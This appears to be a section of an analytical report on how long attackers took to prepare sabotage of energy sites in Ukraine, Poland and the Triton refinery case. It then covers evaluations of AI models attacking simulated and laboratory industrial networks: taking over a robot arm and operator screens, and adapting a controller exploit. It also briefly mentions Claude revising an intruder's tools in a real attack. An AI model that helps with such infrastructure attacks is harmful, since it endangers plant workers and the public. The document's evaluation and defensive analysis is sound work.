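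Investigators disagree about when the attackers got in. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, dates the intrusion to more than six months before the blackout. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) traces it back to May 2014, about 19 months before the blackout, when a malicious email infected one of the power companies. But that email was part of a campaign aimed at Ukraine's railway administration, and nobody has shown that the infection led to the blackout.

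In that time the attackers had to learn how to operate three different control systems, one at each company. They also wrote software that permanently disabled communications devices at the substations, so that the control rooms could not close the breakers again. SANS and E-ISAC have high confidence that the attackers tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment. Both organizations consider the attackers' greatest strength to be their ability to carry out long reconnaissance, rather than their tools or technical expertise.

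Most of this was knowledge of particular sites. The attackers needed to know which breakers to open and how each company's screens worked, but little about the physics of a power grid. Some of the information was public. Anyone could find out online who had supplied the three control systems, and equipment makers had published details of what they had installed.

Power was back within about six hours, but more than two months later the companies still could not operate the substation breakers remotely. The attackers had ruined communications devices and computer hard drives but had done little damage to the grid itself. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the blackout was short and affected a small share of the country's customers.

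### A more ambitious attack with a smaller effect, December 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, attackers cut off a single substation outside Kyiv that belonged to Ukrenergo, the national transmission company. They had written software, which security companies call Industroyer or Crashoverride, to do what people had done by hand the year before. It could communicate with grid equipment using several standard protocols. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes the operation as the first grid attack in which malware caused the physical effect semi-autonomously.

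Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on this attack estimates that the attackers first entered Ukrenergo's office network around early February 2016, a little over ten months before the blackout. They began stealing the passwords that let them into the substation's control network only on 1 December, 16 days before the blackout. They had probably written much of Industroyer by then, since software that complex is hard to write in two weeks.

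The blackout lasted just over an hour. The utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes (Slowik, 2018). The attack had a smaller effect than the one in 2015.

Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers' main goal was to damage transmission equipment, not to cause the blackout (SecurityWeek, *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*). They had also tried to disable protective relays, which guard equipment against excessive current. Slowik thinks they wanted this protection to be missing when the utility restored power, so that a surge could cause damage that might take months to repair. The attempt failed because of errors in their code. They also reached far fewer of the utility's control systems than they had intended.

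Slowik inferred this goal from what the software tried to do, and no one has evidence of what the attackers said to each other. But they could have caused a blackout without touching the relays, so it is hard to see why they would have tried to disable them if they wanted only a blackout. Idaho National Laboratory interprets the attack in much the same way, but it worked from published reports, so its interpretation adds little independent support.

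Even with working code, the plan might not have succeeded. Slowik notes that transmission systems have other safeguards, and Dragos describes physical destruction only as a possible final result. To break the equipment, the attackers would have needed to know how the other safeguards on Ukrenergo's grid would respond. After ten months in its network, they had not even confirmed that their own code worked against the relays. Tests on identical relays would probably have exposed the errors, so inadequate testing seems to have contributed to the failure at least as much as gaps in engineering knowledge.

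### An old tool for new targets, April 2022

On 8 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers tried to black out part of the country with Industroyer2, a reworked version of the 2016 malware Industroyer. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2023), they reused the part of Industroyer that opens circuit breakers and tailored it to eight high-voltage substations of a regional energy company. They also planted several wipers, programs that erase a computer's data, to slow the recovery.

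The company, Ukraine's national cyber response team and the Slovak security firm ESET stopped the attack before it caused an outage. The attack could have cut power to more than two million people, roughly nine times the number of customers who lost power in 2015. Because one customer is often a whole household, the ratio of people affected is smaller.

The attackers had been inside the company for at least 51 days. This is much less than the ten months in 2016, but nobody knows how they got in, and they may have arrived before the first traces that investigators found.

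The attackers behind Industroyer2 could reuse software they already had for operating breakers. But the malware also contained the network addresses and other details of the eight substations, which they could only have collected from the company or from someone who knew its network. The copy built for Ukraine would therefore have been useless against an American utility until someone had repeated the reconnaissance there. Sandworm's methods might well transfer, and eSecurity Planet's *Critical Infrastructure, ICS/SCADA Systems Under Attack by Advanced Threat Groups* warned at the time that they could take down energy companies anywhere in the world.

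Pipedream, a toolkit that American agencies and security companies disclosed in the same month, could be reused more widely. Its developers designed it for industrial controllers that come from more than one manufacturer and are common in many industries. Investigators found it before anyone was known to have used it to cause harm.

An attacker with a toolkit like Pipedream doesn't have to write new software for each target, but would still have to learn what the controllers at a given plant do and what would happen if they behaved differently. Pipedream is good evidence that well-funded attackers were investing in tools for use against many plants before capable AI models were available. There is no public record of how long it took to build or how long an attack with it would take, so it is weak evidence about whether attacks became faster.

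### Two months of development, October 2022

The strongest evidence that attacks were getting faster comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, which investigated a power cut at an unnamed Ukrainian organisation on 10 October 2022. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) attribute the attack to Sandworm and reconstruct the following timeline.

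| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| June or earlier | Sandworm enters the organisation's office network |
| About July | Sandworm probably reaches the system that controls the substations |
| 23 September | Date on one of the files used in the attack |
| 10 October | The power goes out as Russia begins several days of missile strikes |
| 12 October | Sandworm erases data on office computers |

Mandiant concludes from the gap between July and late September that Sandworm may have developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. The control software already had a function for carrying out lists of instructions, so Sandworm did not need malware like Industroyer. It used this function to send commands to the substations, most likely to open breakers. The organisation was running an outdated version that left the function open by default, although the manufacturer had closed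 it in newer versions since 2014.

The two months are an estimate based on one file date and on signs of when Sandworm reached the control system. Mandiant did not recover the commands. The attackers may have worked on the method elsewhere before July, or they may have needed only a few days of work, so the true time could be longer or shorter. They also seem to have been ready up to three weeks before they struck. Mandiant suggests that they may have been waiting for a particular moment, but lacks the evidence to say whether it was the missile strikes.

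Proska and colleagues argue that Sandworm could probably develop similar attacks quickly against other manufacturers' control systems. This is reasonable for attacks meant to cause a power cut, since many control systems have comparable functions. But they extrapolate from a single case, and Mandiant sells help with such incidents.

### Poland, December 2025

Three years later, on 29 December 2025, attackers hit Polish energy sites during cold, snowy weather. The best-known attack, discussed earlier as a near miss, was on more than 30 wind and solar sites. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national cyber response team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

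At the wind and solar sites, the attackers damaged the software of devices that connect each site's substation with the grid company. The grid company lost remote control, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, although losing all the affected sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

It is unclear how long the attackers had been inside, partly because they erased the records on the devices they had entered through. The earliest dated change to an operator display was on 8 December, three weeks before the attack. Many devices still had the passwords set at the factory or during installation, and companies in the industry often use the same password at several sites. This helps explain how the attackers could hit more than 30 sites in one morning. They had partly automated the damage, which required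 knowledge of the devices but hardly any knowledge of how a wind farm works.

The attackers also targeted a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Intruders had been active there between March and July 2025 and showed particular interest in its industrial control systems. More intrusions followed late in the year and ended in an attempt to erase the plant's computers, which its security software blocked. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible for both periods. If they were, they had nine months of access without interrupting the heat supply, and in the end they tried to destroy data rather than attack boilers or turbines.

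The shortest preparation took 11 days, before an attack on a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, based on more than three months of investigation, reports that the attackers came from one of the wind farms, over a private mobile network that the grid company ran for both sites. They began searching this network on 18 December and attacked on 29 December. They stopped several of the plant's controllers and locked the staff out, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment equipment. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

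The attackers failed to connect to certain motor controls, and CERT Polska thinks they had not finished their reconnaissance. Contractors were working at the plant that day, and its managers at first blamed them for the shutdown. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks. Otherwise, the incident might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake, as similar attacks elsewhere may have been.

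### Comparing the preparation times

| Attack | Access before the attack | Knowledge built into it | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | More than 6 months, possibly 19 | How to operate three companies' control systems and disable their communications devices | About 225,000 customers without power | About 6 hours; remote control still missing after 2 months |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | About 10 months | Several of the grid's communication standards and one substation's equipment | Blackout in and around Kyiv; failed attempt on protective relays | Just over an hour |
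| Ukraine, April 2022 | At least 51 days | Network details of eight substations | None, because defenders stopped it | No power to restore |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | At least 3 to 4 months, with up to 3 in the control system | How to use functions of the victim's own control software | Power cut of undisclosed size | Undisclosed |
| Poland, wind and solar sites, December 2025 | At least 3 weeks at some sites | How to disable several makers' devices | Loss of remote control at more than 30 sites | No power to restore |
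| Poland, large heat and power plant, December 2025 | Possibly 9 months | The plant's computer network and accounts | None, because security software blocked it | No heat to restore |
| Poland, smaller heat and power plant, December 2025 | 11 days | Which controllers to stop | Turbine and water treatment shut down; no customers affected | Short outage |

The longest figure for preparation in 2015, 19 months, and the shortest for 2025, 11 days, are measured from different starting points, so comparing them is misleading. The 19 months run from the first email that could have let the attackers into a company's office network. The 11 days run from when the 2025 attackers, who had already broken into the wind farm, first searched a network that led directly to a plant's controls.

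The time from first entry to blackout is a fairer way to compare the Ukrainian attacks. If the early entry date for the 2015 attack is right, that time fell by almost four-fifths, from 19 months to about four in the October 2022 attack. SANS and E-ISAC say only that the 2015 attackers had access for more than six months, which would mean a fall of at least a third. If their access began in March 2015, when the SANS and E-ISAC timeline starts, the time fell by more than half. Even a fall of a third is uncertain, because Mandiant says that Sandworm may have got in before June 2022.

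By another measure, attacks became slower. In 2016 the attackers took 16 days from stealing the substation passwords to cutting the power, whereas in 2022 Sandworm was probably in the control system for about three months. But Industroyer, the malware used in 2016, must have been largely finished before those 16 days began, so the comparison mainly shows how much the answer depends on the starting point chosen.

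The evidence that the attackers changed how they worked is stronger. Mandiant found that both attacks of 2022 had fewer separate parts than those of 2015 and 2016 and were easier to launch. It had seen the same aim of simplifying attacks in documents that set out requirements for Russian hacking tools. Sandworm was evidently trying to save time, and reusing Industroyer and the victim's own software could plausibly have helped. Preparation for a power cut therefore probably became shorter before capable AI models arrived, though the dates are too rough to tell by how much.

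The Polish attacks are not evidence that this trend continued, because capable AI models were widely available by the end of 2025. They show only that a quick attack was possible by then. Factory-set passwords and a poorly separated network explain much of the speed of the attack on the smaller plant.

### Practice and the bar for newcomers

Sandworm's later attacks could have become quicker even if no part of the work had become easier. Some of what a group learns in one attack is useful in the next, and some applies only to the site:

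Preparation time = work that carries over + work on the new site

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group needs eight months to learn how grid equipment works and build its tools, and another four months to study each company it targets. It needs 12 months to prepare its first attack but only four to prepare its second, because it already has the skills and tools. The group's preparation time has fallen by two-thirds, but a newcomer would still need 12 months.

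The Ukrainian record fits this pattern. The makers of Industroyer2 already understood the tool, and by October 2022 Sandworm had been attacking Ukrainian electricity companies for at least seven years. The record includes no new attackers, so it provides no evidence that such attacks were becoming easier for anyone else.

Poland might be an exception. CERT Polska found that the servers and other infrastructure used in the attack overlapped heavily with those of a different group, which Cisco calls Static Tundra and Symantec calls Dragonfly. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* reports that this group is linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and that other security firms suspect Sandworm. If CERT Polska is right, a second Russian group had learned to sabotage energy sites. This was the first destructive operation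 publicly attributed to the group.

Although the group was new to sabotage, it had long shown an interest in the energy sector and an ability to attack industrial devices, and it presumably had state support. Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by SecurityWeek that he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on energy in a NATO or EU country. The lack of other known cases would be surprising if ordinary criminals and activists could now carry out such attacks, though many of them may not want to.

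Ginter and colleagues describe the 2025 hacktivist attacks on the Norwegian dam and the small Polish hydroelectric plant as apparently "low tech". The controls were open to the internet, so the attacks would have been just as easy years earlier. They therefore also do not suggest that attacks have become easier.

### Faster disruption without faster destruction

The attackers of Ukraine's grid seem to have saved time partly by attempting less. Of their attacks, only the one in 2016 is known to have included an attempt to wreck grid equipment, and that attempt failed. In April 2022 the attackers wanted to open breakers and erase computers, and that October they probably opened breakers and then erased computers.

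Mandiant attributes the simpler attacks to the faster pace of wartime operations, an example of the trade-off Maschmeyer described between speed, intensity and control. A military that wants a blackout around the time of a missile strike gains little from spending another year preparing to attack the protective relays, especially when a missile can destroy a transformer. Sandworm's use of simpler attacks therefore doesn't prove that it couldn't do more.

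Attackers did become efficient at doing lasting damage to control equipment. In Ukraine in 2015 they ruined the devices that linked control rooms with substations, and in Poland ten years later they disabled several kinds of device at dozens of sites within hours. Such damage can be costly because operators may have to replace every device. Attackers can reuse the same knowledge of a device at every site, and they need very little knowledge of the process. The turbines, transformers and power lines survived both attacks.

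There are too few cases to tell whether attacks that destroy machinery became faster. Stuxnet, which probably destroyed centrifuges, took at least two years to prepare. Triton followed a long intrusion and caused no lasting damage. Neither was an attack on a power grid, and their targets and outcomes were too different to compare directly.

These limits affect what an attack in 2026 could show about AI. If Sandworm cut the power to a Ukrainian town after two months of work, it would only be repeating what it had probably done by October 2022. Practice would be a much weaker explanation if people with no industrial experience carried out the same attack against a utility that had not left its controls exposed, or if any group deliberately damaged a transformer or turbine after only a few months of work.

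## Triton: access without a finished attack

On the evening of 4 August 2017, safety controllers shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a huge refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The operators saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. Investigators eventually found malware in the controllers, which were from Schneider Electric's Triconex line. Security companies named the malware Triton. The attackers had reached the equipment meant to prevent explosions and gas leaks and had changed the software running on it, but they destroyed nothing.

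### From the office network to the safety controllers

It is unclear how long the attackers had been inside. According to press reports, they were in the company's office network as early as 2014. An FBI notice, reproduced by the sanctions database OpenSanctions, alleges a conspiracy that began by August 2014, but it covers energy facilities in the United States and abroad, so this break-in may have come later. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) dates the break-in only to May 2017 or earlier.

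The last part of the intrusion took about ten days. The laboratory dates the first specific signs of it, including access to the safety system's engineering workstation, to around 23 May. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that, according to American prosecutors, the attackers then read records about the safety system in the plant's data historian, went from there to a workstation connected to the safety controllers, and studied how the two communicated. On 2 June they allegedly installed an early version of Triton on one controller, and within minutes the controller shut the refinery down.

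### Two shutdowns and a wrong diagnosis

Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller at the plant and then took it to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, according to a 2019 investigation by E&E News. The staff attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after a week.

In CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who worked on the response to the second shutdown, describes the June inquiry as a missed opportunity to find the attackers. He is probably right, but he was judging with hindsight. Controllers sometimes fail, and the US Department of Homeland Security later called compromising a safety system remotely "a nearly unprecedented feat", so engineers in June 2017 had little reason to suspect an attack.

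The mistake gave the attackers two more months, in which they tested their programs repeatedly. They then installed an updated version of Triton, which copied itself to other controllers within hours. On 4 August six controllers started a safety shutdown, and this time the outage lasted ten days.

Idaho National Laboratory describes the event as a complete shutdown and puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. That seems low, because the company's annual sales of more than $9 billion come to about $1 million an hour. E&E News reports that only part of the complex stopped, which would explain some of the difference. In both accounts, the event disrupted operations but was not destructive.

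After the second shutdown, engineers looked beyond the controllers and noticed unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company and part-owner of the refinery, sent a team that included Gutmanis. They found the files that made up Triton, along with much other malware, and at first could not rule out an insider. When the attackers realised they had been spotted, they deleted their tools from the workstations and fought to keep their access while staff changed the passwords. Idaho National Laboratory dates full understanding of the attack to November, when Dragos released its analysis, about five months after the first shutdown.

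Prosecutors allege that the attackers broke into the office network again some weeks after the August shutdown, looking for records of how the refinery had responded. If so, they still wanted to learn about the site after their malware had failed twice.

### Why the controllers shut the plant down

The attackers needed to know how a safety controller stores and checks its own software, which few process engineers do. Someone who has run a refinery for decades knows what makes a furnace dangerous but has no reason to learn this. Triton was built for one model of Triconex controller and one version of its internal software, and it exploited a flaw that the manufacturer did not know about, so its developers had to understand the product almost as well as its designers did.

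Andrew Kling, Schneider Electric's director of cybersecurity, said the attackers had "unlimited resources". His company had made the controllers and missed the June attack, so it had a reason to portray the attackers as formidable. The malware is better evidence of their skill, because they could hardly have written it without studying the controllers for a long time.

Attackers can reuse some of this knowledge, since other plants have the same controllers. But Triton would have needed changes to work on a different version of the controller, and it could alter a controller only if staff had left its physical key in the position that allows reprogramming. At Petro Rabigh, staff had left the key in that position on at least six controllers.

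Because a safety controller can break, it runs the same program on several processors and compares them. If they disagree, the controller may no longer be able to protect the plant, so it shuts the process down. Investigators found that such a comparison had failed in August. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), an American defence study, likewise attributes the safe shutdown to a failed check of the controller's code.

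The designers had built this check to catch faulty hardware and software, and it also caught the intruders' faulty software, even though nobody at the plant suspected an attack. But the check responded to disagreement between the processors, so it might not have stopped malware that kept them in agreement.

### What disabling a safety system allows

A building does not catch fire because its sprinklers have failed. In the same way, a refinery with a disabled safety system can go on running normally for a long time. The danger comes when something else goes wrong and the shutdown that should follow does not happen. For rare events, the risk to a plant whose safety system is not working is roughly:

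Chance of a dangerous event ≈ dangerous events per year × years without protection

Suppose that the process gets into a state that requires a safety shutdown once in ten years, and that attackers disable the safety system for two months:

0.1 × 2/12 ≈ 0.017

The chance that the plant needs the safety system during that time is about one in 60. The chance of an accident is lower still, because the operators may step in and relief valves may open. The frequency is invented to illustrate why an attacker who wants an accident can't rely on waiting for one.

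After disabling the safety controllers, an attacker would still have to manipulate the process itself to create a dangerous state. According to an article circulated by the mailing list InfoSec News, the consequences could have been catastrophic if the intruders had disabled the controllers and then used other software to make equipment malfunction. That second step requires the site-specific process knowledge that Green and colleagues described.

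The attackers had the access they needed for the second step. E&E News reports that investigators thought the attackers had also breached the refinery's ordinary control system and could have taken over the rest of the plant. But no published account describes a prepared attack on the process. The attackers may have had one ready, or intended to build one once they had secure control of the safety system, or had no immediate plan to cause an accident.

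Triton's design is clearer evidence that the attackers accepted a risk to life than that they wanted deaths. It is hard to think of a harmless reason for secretly tampering with a safety system, and an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide at a refinery could kill many workers. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos and co-author of the two-stage model, went further and called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people", according to SecurityWeek. Sources told E&E News that the attackers had not meant to cause the August shutdown and were trying to keep hidden access until the right moment. FireEye, the American security company whose subsidiary Mandiant investigated the intrusion, thought the activity was consistent with a state "preparing for an attack".

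### The Russian institute and its later targets

Investigators first suspected Iran because hackers linked to Iran had probed the refinery's network, and Iran and Saudi Arabia were rivals. But in October 2018 FireEye attributed the intrusion with high confidence to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a state institute in Moscow. The evidence included that someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to read public reports about Triton, and that one of the attackers' tools contained a distinctive nickname that had also appeared on Russian social media.

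FireEye was more cautious about saying that the institute had written Triton itself. It had no specific proof and inferred this from the institute's expertise. It also could not rule out that employees had acted without permission, though it thought this less plausible. The motive remains puzzling, because relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving at the time. Some observers suggested that the hackers were using the refinery for practice.

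The US government later went further than FireEye. U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* (2022) states outright that the institute developed Triton and used it against the plant. The Treasury had sanctioned the institute in 2020, and in March 2022 it added an employee, Evgeny Gladkikh, and two of the institute's leaders. Sources disagree about how the attackers got in. The Treasury's statement says the malware arrived through phishing, whereas E&E News and Idaho National Laboratory blame a badly configured firewall.

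That same month, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Gladkikh that a grand jury had returned in June 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the charges, which include attempting to damage an energy facility. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while everything appeared normal, and that a fault in the deployed malware caused both shutdowns. Gladkikh is presumed innocent unless convicted.

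The indictment also covers an attempted intrusion in the United States. According to *Feds allege destructive Russian hackers targeted US oil refineries*, an Ars Technica article reposted on a forum, the institute's staff began researching American refineries in February 2018. They looked for government papers on which refineries had the most capacity and what fires or explosions there might do. Gladkikh then allegedly searched for public information about the control systems of a company that owned several of the refineries, and tried unsuccessfully to break into its network from March to July.

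If the allegations are true, these attackers had experience with safety controllers and could find general information about their targets in public sources, but this time they could not get past the company's network defences. In 2019 Dragos found that the group had also scanned the networks of at least 20 American electricity companies and facilities, but it published no evidence of more than superficial attempts to get in. The FBI warned in 2022 that the group was still active against the energy sector. There is no public evidence that the group has disabled another safety system.

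### A high barrier or a small error

Triton can be read as showing that the barrier to destruction is very high. A state institute with specialised staff got into the right network and reached the right controllers. The institute wrote a tool for them that exploited a flaw their manufacturer didn't know about, but still failed twice. A less capable group would presumably do worse, and even a group that succeeded with the safety controllers would still have to attack the process itself.

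The attackers may have been in the company's office network since 2014, but nobody knows how much of that time they spent working on the refinery, so their long stay adds less to this case than it appears to. The August shutdown came 73 days after the first specific signs of the intrusion, which is a short time for something so difficult. Two failures are also a small sample. If each attempt had an even chance of success, both would fail a quarter of the time.

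The opposite reading of the same failure is that the attackers were one correction away from hidden control of the safety system, and that better testing would probably have produced that correction. They had already gained access and altered the controllers, and an error in their own code exposed them. They were also improving. The first version of the code tripped a controller within minutes, while the second spread to several controllers before anything happened.

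AI might help attackers fix faulty code faster. At Monterrey, Claude revised the intruder's tools within hours as reports of failures came in, whereas two months passed between Triton's two shutdowns. Coding errors also spoiled the 2016 attempt on Ukraine's protective relays. If weak testing caused both failures, a tool that easily finds programming errors could help attackers more than one that explains how refineries work.

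But a small error can still be hard to find. A fault in software for a safety controller may appear only when the device's processors run it and compare results, so someone reading the code could miss it. Finding it might take a real controller of the same model or a very accurate imitation. AI can't supply the hardware, and how reliably models handle industrial equipment has to be tested. The attackers also seem to have done some testing in the refinery itself, where a mistake was likely to reveal them. They may have had no suitable equipment of their own, or their equipment may have behaved differently from the refinery's.

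A small error may have been all that kept the attackers from secretly controlling the safety controllers, but to cause an explosion they would still have had to manipulate the process and get past whatever other protections remained. Calling Triton a failed attempt to destroy the refinery goes too far, because the attackers never got as far as trying to manipulate the process. The case therefore can't show how hard they would have found it.

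The most useful evidence for deciding between these readings would show whether the attackers had an identical safety controller to practise on. If they had tested Triton thoroughly on one and it still failed in the refinery, the difficulty would lie in the equipment and the site, and better software tools would probably have changed little. If they had hardly tested it, the failure would be better evidence of haste than of a high barrier.

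Schneider Electric and the investigators may also know how hard the error was to find and correct. An experiment in a closed laboratory could address the AI question directly. Specialists would look for known faults in safety-controller software, some with an AI model and some without, and some with only the code and others with the hardware as well. If the model helped specialists who had only the code a great deal, that would support the second reading. If specialists found the faults only when they had the hardware, equipment would remain a barrier that AI had not removed.

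None of this would show whether the attackers could have caused an accident after disabling the safety system. To determine that, investigators would need evidence of what the attackers had planned for the process, such as stolen engineering documents or software written for the refinery's ordinary control system. If the attackers had a finished plan, the coding error prevented a nearly complete attack, but if they had no plan, they still had most of the work of destroying the refinery to do.

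## What AI models do in industrial test environments

No public account of an attack shows whether an AI model can work out how a particular plant behaves and what would damage it. Even at Monterrey, Claude got no further than a login page. The available evidence comes from laboratory tests in which models attack simulated or isolated networks. The results depend heavily on where researchers start the model, how much help they give it and which obstacles they include.

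Test designers also choose what counts as success. A model can reach a machine's controls and move it without identifying which movement would break it, so a test that ends when the machine moves measures access more than process knowledge.

### Getting through the office network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack or defence. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two of them. The Last Ones involves a 32-step attack on a company's office network, which AISI thinks would take people about 20 hours. Cooling Tower involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

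AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that they got further when they could use more computing power. The relationship was logarithmic:

Progress ≈ a + b × log₁₀(computing power used)

Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore added about the same amount of progress. A model that gained three steps from one tenfold increase would probably gain roughly three more from the next, and AISI saw no point at which the gains stopped. A model that fails on a range may just have run out of computing power.

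In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It could not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it got stuck in the IT sections of that range, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack OT.

A month later, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that no model had done this before. It does not report where the other seven attempts failed, but the total sets a limit. To complete the range, the model had to get through both its IT and its industrial parts:

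Share of attempts completed = share that got through the IT part × share of those that also finished the industrial part

The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so it finished the industrial part in at least 30 per cent of the attempts that got through the IT part. If IT problems caused all seven failures, the figure was 100 per cent. Ten attempts are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the model could complete the industrial steps.

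The range was an easy target in some ways, because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

The Cooling Tower range is better evidence of whether models can do site-specific work than a simulated office network, because part of the attack takes place in an industrial control system. But AISI built the range around a seven-step attack, and a model might complete those steps by persistent trial and error, without judging what the same commands would do to a real plant.

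AISI also estimates how fast models are improving at hacking in general. It measures the length of a task by how long an expert would need to complete it. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of the tasks models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. However, these tasks test skills such as finding weaknesses in websites and working out how a program functions, and the longest would take an expert 12 hours. Learning how one refinery behaves takes much longer and depends on much more than software.

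By December the office network had become a much smaller obstacle. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's hardest range so far. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Zero Energy as the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, which experts spent five months building. It contains no power station, despite its name. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the range's designers put it through a security review and deliberately left no way in.

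GPT-6.2 Astra took over the test network without human help in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

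Zero Energy has no controllers, so it can't show whether a model can do site-specific industrial work. But the result does suggest that the best models at the end of 2026 would do better on Cooling Tower than the three completions in ten attempts recorded in May. Mythos Preview's trouble in April was with IT, and a model that can break into a hardened office network would probably have less trouble with that.

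### From the perimeter to a robot arm

Booz Allen, an American government contractor that sells cybersecurity services, tested models on real industrial equipment. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an imitation factory in the company's Virginia laboratory. It had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, supervisory software, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a working plant.

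Booz Allen gave the models the boundaries of the networks they were to examine, but no program code, engineering documents or advice about industrial systems. The models met all eight objectives. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a model got from the perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found a robot arm, took control of it and moved it.

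The models achieved all eight objectives, but this count does not show how reliably their attempts succeeded. Firewalls and other security tools slowed them down or flagged their activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting kept a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another way. In a working plant, staff might have acted on the warnings, although 16 minutes would have left them very little time.

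The models also needed a person's approval before taking any action with physical effects. This was a sensible precaution and probably didn't inflate the results much, since the person gave them permission rather than advice.

The only reported physical result was that a robot arm moved, which is its normal function. To break the arm on purpose, an attacker would need to know its limits and whatever prevents it from exceeding them. The objective did not require that knowledge.

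The models' actions before the arm moved are more interesting for site-specific work. Given only the network boundaries, they identified equipment and worked out how it was connected. One model found a gateway linked to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. In another test, a model noticed a protective relay, recognised it as critical to safety and worked out a possible way to gain control of it.

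An intruder at an unfamiliar plant would have to do much the same, and few could do it quickly. But it does not amount to the slow work that Green and colleagues described of matching individual values in a control system to the physical process.

A model also took over the operator display. It first edited the wrong version of the display, which had no visible effect, then corrected the mistake and filled the control room's screen with its own content. It wrote that an attacker could command the controllers and “make the operator screens lie” at the same time. A destructive attack needs both, but an obviously altered screen alerts the operators. It is much harder to fake readings that look normal to people who watch the plant every day.

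Pogorelec says the models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own communication methods, as a skilled engineer could have done. The models were faster, combining in a single run work that used to take several specialists days. The speed comparison seems to be with ordinary practice rather than with a human team on the same testbed, and Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the threat. Still, the test is the best evidence so far that a model can gather some kinds of site knowledge without being given documents.

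In an earlier exercise, in summer 2025, Anthropic and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. This exercise depended more on its researchers, who had built tools for the model to use. When one of these tools failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude switched to another known method. Anthropic fairly describes this as resourceful, but the problem Claude solved concerned Windows rather than water treatment.

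### Writing tools and interpreting records

In September 2026 the security company Forescout reported how well Claude could adapt its researchers' working attack on one controller to a similar model from the same manufacturer. According to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, the work took 8 hours 32 minutes and cost $535.74.

That price covers only the use of the AI model, not the researchers' time, the controller or the earlier work that produced the original attack. Claude's first attempts failed, and it wasted a lot of time on false leads until the researchers steered it away from them. They also switched to a more capable version of Claude partway through. Daniel dos Santos, who leads Forescout's research, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude had needed help “to focus on what to exploit and how”. Forescout concluded that “substantial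 barriers remain”.

A newer model might need less help. The more capable version in this test was Claude Opus 4.6, which AISI had found in April to be weaker than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while Mythos Preview averaged 22.

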